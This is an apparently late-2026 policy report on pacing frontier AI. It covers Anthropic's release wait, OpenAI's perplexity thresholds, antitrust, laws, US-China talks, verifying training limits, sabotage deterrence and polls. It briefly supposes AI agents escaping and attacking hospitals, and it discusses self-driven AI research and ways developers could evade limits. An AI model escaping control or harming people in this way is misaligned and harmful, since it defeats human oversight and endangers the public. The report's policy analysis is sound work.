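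Amodei says even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Whether a legally required delay would do this depends on how the law defines the forbidden work. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from its own wait, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as such research. Safety research is hard to separate from other research because software that speeds up safety experiments can usually speed up others too. A developer might also argue that a small upgrade doesn't advance the frontier. An evaluator who can see what a model is used for could catch obvious evasions, but someone would still have to rule on the doubtful cases.

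### The trouble with perplexity

OpenAI's thresholds need a measure of capability that all developers can use. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity on a text of *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*,

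where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better). OpenAI says that abilities it calls transformative appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models scored below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more at about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that its models typically gave the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 45% at a score of 0.8. It would be about 50% at 0.7.

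Perplexity has two advantages as a measure. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's score before finishing its training, so a developer might be able to tell in advance that a planned model would cross a limit. A limit on computing power would also miss improvements that get more capability from the same chips, whereas perplexity reflects them if they occur in pretraining.

The main weakness of a limit based on perplexity is that it misses gains made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

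Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and rivals' models can't be tested on that code unless OpenAI shares it. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log probability of −800. The model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while the one that uses 900 longer tokens scores 0.89. A developer trying to stay above a limit could choose longer tokens. Measuring the score per character on a common text would fix this, but the text would have to stay secret so that no developer could train on it.

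According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also admits that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity score. As models approach it, smaller changes in perplexity will represent larger gains in intelligence, so regulators wouldn't know how far apart to place the thresholds. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit or date, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that developers' scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI sensibly proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but those would have to catch everything that happens after pretraining.

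### Could a joint slowdown be illegal?

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", which means a court condemns them without considering whether they had any benefits. Agreements among competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se too.

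If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone their next models by three months, customers would get better models later, and none of the three would have to worry about losing customers to the others in the meantime. A careful developer would want the agreement for that protection from competition, but the same protection makes it look like a cartel. Anyone injured by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for serious violations, so even a small chance of losing in court may deter companies.

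The companies would reply that they were preventing a disaster, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is too dangerous, and that arguments for an exception belong in Congress. Developers could try to distinguish their case by calling the agreement a safety standard, since courts are often more lenient towards standards that are open to everyone. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

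Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. If AI developers set their own common safety standard, they could likewise agree never to exceed it.

Companies can coordinate without a written agreement. For example, Anthropic can publish its 14-day wait, and OpenAI can independently decide to copy it. Companies can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, because the courts protect joint petitions to government. But a president's encouragement doesn't make a private agreement legal, as the Supreme Court made clear in a 1940 case about oil companies.

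Rules on sharing cyber threat information offer a partial model for an antitrust exception. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said properly designed sharing was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The information is usually technical, such as the signature of a piece of malware, and very different from prices or business plans. Congress added an exemption in 2015, but it doesn't allow companies to exchange "information regarding future competitive planning".

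By analogy, developers should be able to warn one another about a way around their safeguards, or share a test for dangerous behaviour. The analogy doesn't extend to a joint slowdown, because the start date of a training run is the kind of future plan that the 2015 exemption leaves out. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Congress could create safe harbours for safety cooperation. It also suggests new guidance confirming that officials will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help with research but might not cover an agreement to delay products.

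American antitrust officials have given companies less guidance in recent years. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who soon became the FTC's chair, opposed the withdrawal, partly because the agencies offered no replacement. A developer can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop a customer from suing. A law requiring developers to slow down would be much safer for them legally than an agreement among themselves.

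### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to benefit itself at the public's expense. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made a similar charge against Amodei's November essay. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, he argued that the biggest developers can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and shut everyone else out. Critics of monopoly can also argue that a joint slowdown would spare the leaders from competing with one another.

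The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies. California's strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend regulating large developers as businesses, the way American law already does in finance and insurance. Either approach would have little effect on a startup that builds video tools on another company's model. If the 90-day wait applied only to the leading companies, smaller rivals might even catch up.

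But the exemption may not last. Anthropic's June framework would eventually replace limits based on computing power with limits based on capability, since dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. That makes sense for safety, because small companies' models can be dangerous too, but it would also bring those companies under rules that large ones had helped to write.

Anthropic's other positions don't fit the charge of regulatory capture very well. A large company seeking protection would normally want one weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. But in passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei says federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from liability. Anthropic could still benefit, because it already does some of what it proposes and its rivals might have to spend more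 to comply. A rule can be good for both Anthropic and the public, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether to adopt it.

Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could stop it. The government's unexplained order against Fable in June shows how officials might use that power. A law could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its standards, give reasons for extending a wait, and defend them in court.

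Doing nothing also has risks. As in the liability example above, even a small cut in the risk of a very large accident can be worth billions of dollars. A rule that achieved this might be worthwhile even if it made the market somewhat less competitive. Nobody has shown that any of the proposed rules would achieve it, so there is good reason to begin with rules that legislators can change and whose effects they can measure.

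### The White House accord and the laws

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, so a company that thinks its rivals are ignoring it can do little more than complain publicly.

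Binding laws differ in whether they can delay a model:

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Can it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditing | Only if the company chooses |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Indirectly, because a company must follow its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | Indirectly, as in California |
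| Illinois's SB 315 | Mainly transparency | Not directly |
| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing serious risks from the most powerful models | Yes, because officials can restrict or withdraw a model |

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. If a developer has promised a pause in its framework, the state can in principle enforce that promise, though the fine is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate SB 53 compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and fears that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and use another in practice.

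New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Disclosure requirements don't let the state block a release, but they can still slow a developer a little, since writing a report takes time and may reveal a problem that embarrasses the developer into waiting.

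Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that sign an accompanying voluntary code also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market. It is less clear how far it applies to a model that an American company uses only internally, in the United States, to build the next one, which is the danger Amodei's wait is meant to address. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it can't order them to stop using a model.

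Amodei's five principles are still an outline for a federal law. The three bills he supports by name concern chips and exports to China, so they wouldn't slow American developers. Before the November elections, many senior Democrats privately said they would rather wait until the next Congress to propose a law on frontier AI. That Congress first meets in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start training its next model.

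## Can rival governments restrain each other?

An American law that slows American developers doesn't bind Chinese ones, so slowing both would take some arrangement between Washington and Beijing. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use the name. The Chinese government's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation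 On AI* (2026), kept "AI" but otherwise nearly matches the White House's.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

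A government also can't pass on a warning it never received. Google, for example, disclosed the Gemini break-ins only months after they happened. The channel will work much better if companies have to report incidents quickly to their own governments. The other government also has to answer when it is contacted. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country.

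Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The US government had not yet published its own account when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* shortly after the meeting.

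The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are very different promises. A general who orders an attack and lets drones choose their own targets would keep the second but break the first.

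VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and Xinhua doesn't mention it. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments stated in writing that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, but each government can cite the other's written statement of it.

Even a written promise to keep a person involved in decisions would leave open how much that person has to do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target is only barely involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

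Writing about the speed of AI development before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump again said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

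### What China says it wants

Chinese officials have criticised the American calls for a slowdown without saying directly what speed they favour. On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. He called for its "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). His statement seems to reject a slowdown, but it leaves Beijing free to discuss limits later.

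Much of the objection was to the chip controls that Amodei wanted alongside a slowdown. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. It also reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. A government can therefore be concerned about safety and still oppose a slowdown.

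According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He also said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. Chinese leaders have repeated the phrase "human control" at each meeting, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how fast. A developer that believes it can supervise its systems could accept the principle without slowing development.

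China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and its founders established it this July, according to a commentary in The Brussels Times. The commentary describes an intergovernmental body centred on open-source models and on the Global South, the poorer countries mostly outside Europe and North America. It could help those countries use and test AI. But an organisation that exists partly to spread Chinese models is an unlikely place to agree to slow their development. The commentary also argues that a slowdown now would mean China accepting a limit on its AI development just as its advantages in energy become clearer.

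### What inspectors would have to check

If both governments decided to slow down, each would want to know that the other had done so. The table shows how much a rival can find out today.

| What an agreement might limit | What a rival can see now | What it can't see without help |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Much of what the leading factories make and sell | Smuggled chips, and who is renting the rest |
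| Data centres | Large sites, from satellite images and building permits | Small sites, and what the chips inside are doing |
| Training runs | Very little until a model comes out | When a run started, how large it is and what it is for |
| Use of models for AI research | What companies choose to publish | Almost everything else |

Large data centres are the easiest to find. One with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts, so analysts can spot its cooling equipment and power lines from above. A site with 1,000 chips needs only a megawatt or two and could fit inside an ordinary building.

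To find a forbidden training run, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors could rerun short pieces of the training to check that the log matched the chips' records.

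Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a hidden run uses a share *q* of all registered chips and inspectors examine *k* of them at random, the chance of catching the run is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a secret project uses 10,000 of them. Inspecting 300 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of detecting the project. If the project used only 1,000 chips, the chance would fall to 26%, though the project would also take about ten times as long. These inspections would miss a project whose chips were never registered, so the first task is to count the chips.

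Small projects also become more dangerous as methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in two years, and inspectors who still checked 300 chips would catch it only 31% of the time. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or increasing the number of checks.

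Modern training is even harder to detect from outside. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when customers use it. An observer who measured only a building's electricity use might struggle to tell the two apart.

Using models for AI research is the hardest activity to check, and probably the most important. An agent that improves training software does much the same work as one that improves a bank's website, so an inspector would have to read records of what the agents did to tell them apart. Those records contain the research secrets that each country most wants to protect. Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish much of this evidence, so it is hard to imagine the company showing it to a Chinese official.

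Inspectors might be able to check some rules without learning a country's secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. If a country evaded one, another might still detect the violation. But they say that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these tools. For now, the United States and China could probably verify a limit on very large new data centres, but not a ban on using AI to build better AI.

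### Could the threat of sabotage do the job instead?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is the executive who had told Trump in an advertisement two months earlier that America must win the "AI war".

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with superintelligence and succeeds, its rivals are at its mercy. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Either way, rivals have a strong reason to stop the project. They could start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the data centres'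 power or cooling, and finally bomb the buildings. A state that expects this has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, because a large AI project is much easier to damage than to protect.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike before the harm occurs, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve.

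A government that plans to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence by attacking it needs very good intelligence. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, could estimate only roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign spy agency would usually know less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making such a bid. If spies detect 80% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one, only about 30% of their alarms will be about real bids. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that was not a bid for superintelligence.

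Replying to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states don't need perfect information about a rival's AI project, and that they could learn enough because the project would involve many chips and people and AI companies are poor at keeping spies out. This is fair while the companies' security stays poor, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both spending heavily to improve it. Security that protects model weights from theft also hides the signs a rival would look for before deciding not to attack.

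States also have to agree on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and improve very quickly. But nothing will clearly mark its start. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research under human supervision. If that share rises to 50% and then to 80%, there may be no single step that seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear powers have also lived with unclear red lines, and that governments can make theirs clearer by talking. Some vagueness may even help, since a state that doesn't know where the line is may stay further from it, though it may also cross the line without realising.

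The last difficulty is keeping an attack from turning into a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These precautions are sensible, but a country may still retaliate if its most valuable industry is attacked.

The best-known case of such sabotage is only modestly encouraging. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which journalists have attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The worm also spread to computers in other countries, which is how security researchers found it. And China, unlike Iran, could do comparable damage to American industry.

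MAIM is more convincing as a prediction than as a policy. Frightened states would probably sabotage one another's projects, and leaders should take that into account before starting a crash programme. But a developer that expects sabotage will hide its work, scatter its computers and perhaps work faster, all of which would make a verified agreement harder to reach. Hendrycks and his co-authors also favour inspections that protect confidential information, which would make their plan much safer.

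### How two rivals agreed to be inspected

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a useful precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still let foreign inspectors onto their bases. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

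A total ban was easier to check than a limit would have been, because a single missile was proof of cheating. If each side could have kept 100 missiles, inspectors would have needed to know whether a missile they found was the 100th or the 101st.

Each government listed how many missiles it had and where they were, and inspectors visited the sites to check the list. They then watched the missiles being cut up, crushed, burned or blown up. For years afterwards they could visit former bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because the Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile, part of which closely resembled the banned SS-20, the Americans could X-ray some of the containers leaving the factory.

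Negotiators also limited what the inspectors could learn. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system. The United States originally demanded the right to inspect any suspicious place at any time. When Soviet leaders became willing to accept this, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right in the United States, and dropped the demand. American AI companies would probably react the same way to Chinese inspectors.

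All of this depended on both governments wanting a deal. Reagan proposed the ban in 1981, when only the Soviet Union had modern missiles of this kind in Europe, and Moscow refused. NATO began deploying its own in 1983, including the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could reach them within minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to remove that threat and reduce military spending. Both sides could also give up these missiles and keep nuclear deterrence, since they still had thousands of other nuclear weapons.

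A comparable AI agreement could ban large undeclared data centres, but not chips, which hospitals and banks also use. Finding one such data centre would prove cheating, much like finding one SS-20. Monitors could watch the gates of the few factories that make advanced chips. They would still need to look inside the declared data centres, and they don't yet have a tool for this comparable to the X-ray machines that missile inspectors use.

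The INF Treaty also shows what can happen once inspections stop. They ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew.

### Countries outside the talks

The INF Treaty had two parties, but it also depended on other governments. Some of the American missiles were in Belgium, Britain, Italy and West Germany, and the Netherlands had prepared a base for others that never arrived. All five governments had to let Soviet inspectors in. West Germany also owned 72 older Pershing missiles, whose warheads were under American control. Moscow wanted these missiles eliminated too, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed that obstacle in August 1987 by promising to scrap them.

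Several countries are in a similar position with AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies rent. An accurate count of the world's chips would need help from these governments, which could ask for a place in the negotiations in return. Taiwan and South Korea might not dare to ask, since they depend on the United States for their defence.

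Countries without a factory or a large data centre have much less to bargain with. According to the commentary in The Brussels Times, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed pacing on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. Neither had a visible effect on Trump and Xi's summit a week later. The commentary warns that the EU could end up regulating only its own use of products made elsewhere. This underrates the EU a little, because American developers want to sell to its 450 million people and have to follow the AI Act to do so.

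Middle powers can also bring the rivals together. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where both the United States and China signed a declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned the problem of controlling it, but they promised only to cooperate and do research. A wider agreement is harder to reach now because, as Stan reports, the United States has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

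The incident channel would be an easier place to start. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked hospitals in Brazil, nothing Trump and Xi have announced would oblige either of them to warn Brazil. Sending the same alert to every country at risk wouldn't slow anyone's research or reveal how a model works. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which the leaders of several of those countries will also attend.

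## What does the public want, and how much do polls show?

In a September 2026 poll, 64% of American adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026). AP-NORC (2026), a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points.

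More Democrats than Republicans said "too fast" (76% compared with 54%), and sampling error would rarely account for more than about six points of that gap. Still, most Republicans disagree with Trump about the pace.

The poll also asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with countries like China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with other countries. But people could call every goal important, so their answers don't show what they would give up to keep AI under human control.

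Few people trust politicians to deal with AI. Thirty-one percent of respondents approved of Trump's handling of it. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

### How the wording changes the answer

Other pollsters have asked about the pace of AI in slightly different words. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February, and YouGov (2026) gives results from May. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll about the use of AI, not its development.

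| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Hardly anyone |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | Not reported | 2% | Not reported |
| Fox News (use of AI, registered voters) | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Few |

The share saying "too fast" is similar in all four polls, and almost nobody wants AI to move faster. That is good evidence that a majority really does think AI is moving too fast. The other answers depend more on the options offered. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC recorded almost nobody as unsure, and its "about right" and "too slow" groups combined were 14 points larger than Pew's. Some of the people who seem content with the pace may have no opinion.

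In March, 51% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was moving faster than they had expected, and 38% said it was moving about as fast as expected. The 51% doesn't contradict the 64%, because someone can be surprised by the speed of AI and still welcome it.

Differences between groups are less stable than the overall majority. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September. Trump had opposed a slowdown by then, which may have changed some Republicans' minds, but differences in the pollsters' methods could also explain several points of the change. The age pattern varies too. In the YouGov poll, people under 45 were more likely than older people to say the pace was about right, while in AP-NORC's poll people under 30 were more concerned than those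 over 60. Gallup (2026) found that young adults had become more sceptical of AI this year.

Wording matters even more when pollsters ask about American leadership. In 2025, Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. Opinion may have changed in between, but much of the difference probably comes from Pew's stronger wording. Advocates of racing and advocates of pacing can therefore each cite an accurate figure that seems to support them.

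The question about parties works the same way. In April, Fox News (2026) asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Among the people in AP-NORC's poll who picked one party, the split was almost identical, at 52% to 48%. But more than half of AP-NORC's respondents picked neither party or trusted both equally, so Fox's result makes voters look more committed to a side than AP-NORC's does.

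### Would people accept falling behind China?

People can say AI is developing too fast without considering the downsides of slowing it, so some pollsters have asked them to choose between speed and something else. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted them to move quickly and accept mistakes.

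Mentioning China seems to make little difference to support for caution. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But the careful option doesn't mention that the United States might fall behind, and few people like to reject a careful approach.

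In April, Change Research, a firm that usually works for Democrats and progressive groups, made voters choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead. A majority chose stricter rules, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Gallup's respondents likewise preferred to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, although most of them also wanted the United States to be ahead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* is compatible with these results, because people can want the lead and still put safety above it.

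It is less clear what people think they would give up by choosing safety. Most Americans told Pew in June 2026 that China was more advanced in AI than the United States, although Epoch AI's index puts American models ahead. A voter who thinks the United States is already behind may see little to lose by choosing safety, or may be more afraid of falling further behind. Telling respondents the size of the American lead before asking the question could move the result in either direction.

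Campaign groups have commissioned polls on the same trade-off. The Future of Life Institute paid for Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults. Nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause. In 2024 Time reported a poll by another advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, in which 82% preferred slowing down. Independent pollsters also find a general preference for caution, so the sponsors didn't invent it. The support for an immediate pause deserves more doubt, because a sponsor chooses which policies to ask about, how to describe them and whether to publish the answers.

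### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in important US allies increasingly see China as the leader in AI. These surveys measured feelings and rankings, so they don't show whether Koreans or Germans would want American developers to slow down.

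In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Even if the figure is accurate, people who like AI products can also want strict controls on superintelligence, so it is weak evidence of whether the Chinese public would support an agreement with Washington.

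### Did AI affect the midterm elections?

The best evidence about AI in the November 2026 elections concerns data centres, which are easier to campaign against than training runs. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But in an NBC poll in October, only 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

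Both figures can be right because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. In the exit poll by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption. The 56% for data centres is fairly low by comparison. When CBS asked voters to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

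Opposition to data centres also crossed party lines, which limits how many votes it could change. CBS News reported separately that most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed it and still voted Republican.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes the best case that opposition to data centres helped Democrats. The survey researchers who wrote it polled 1,000 adults in August. Among those who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. This gap is partly because more Democrats than Republicans oppose data centres, but the association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

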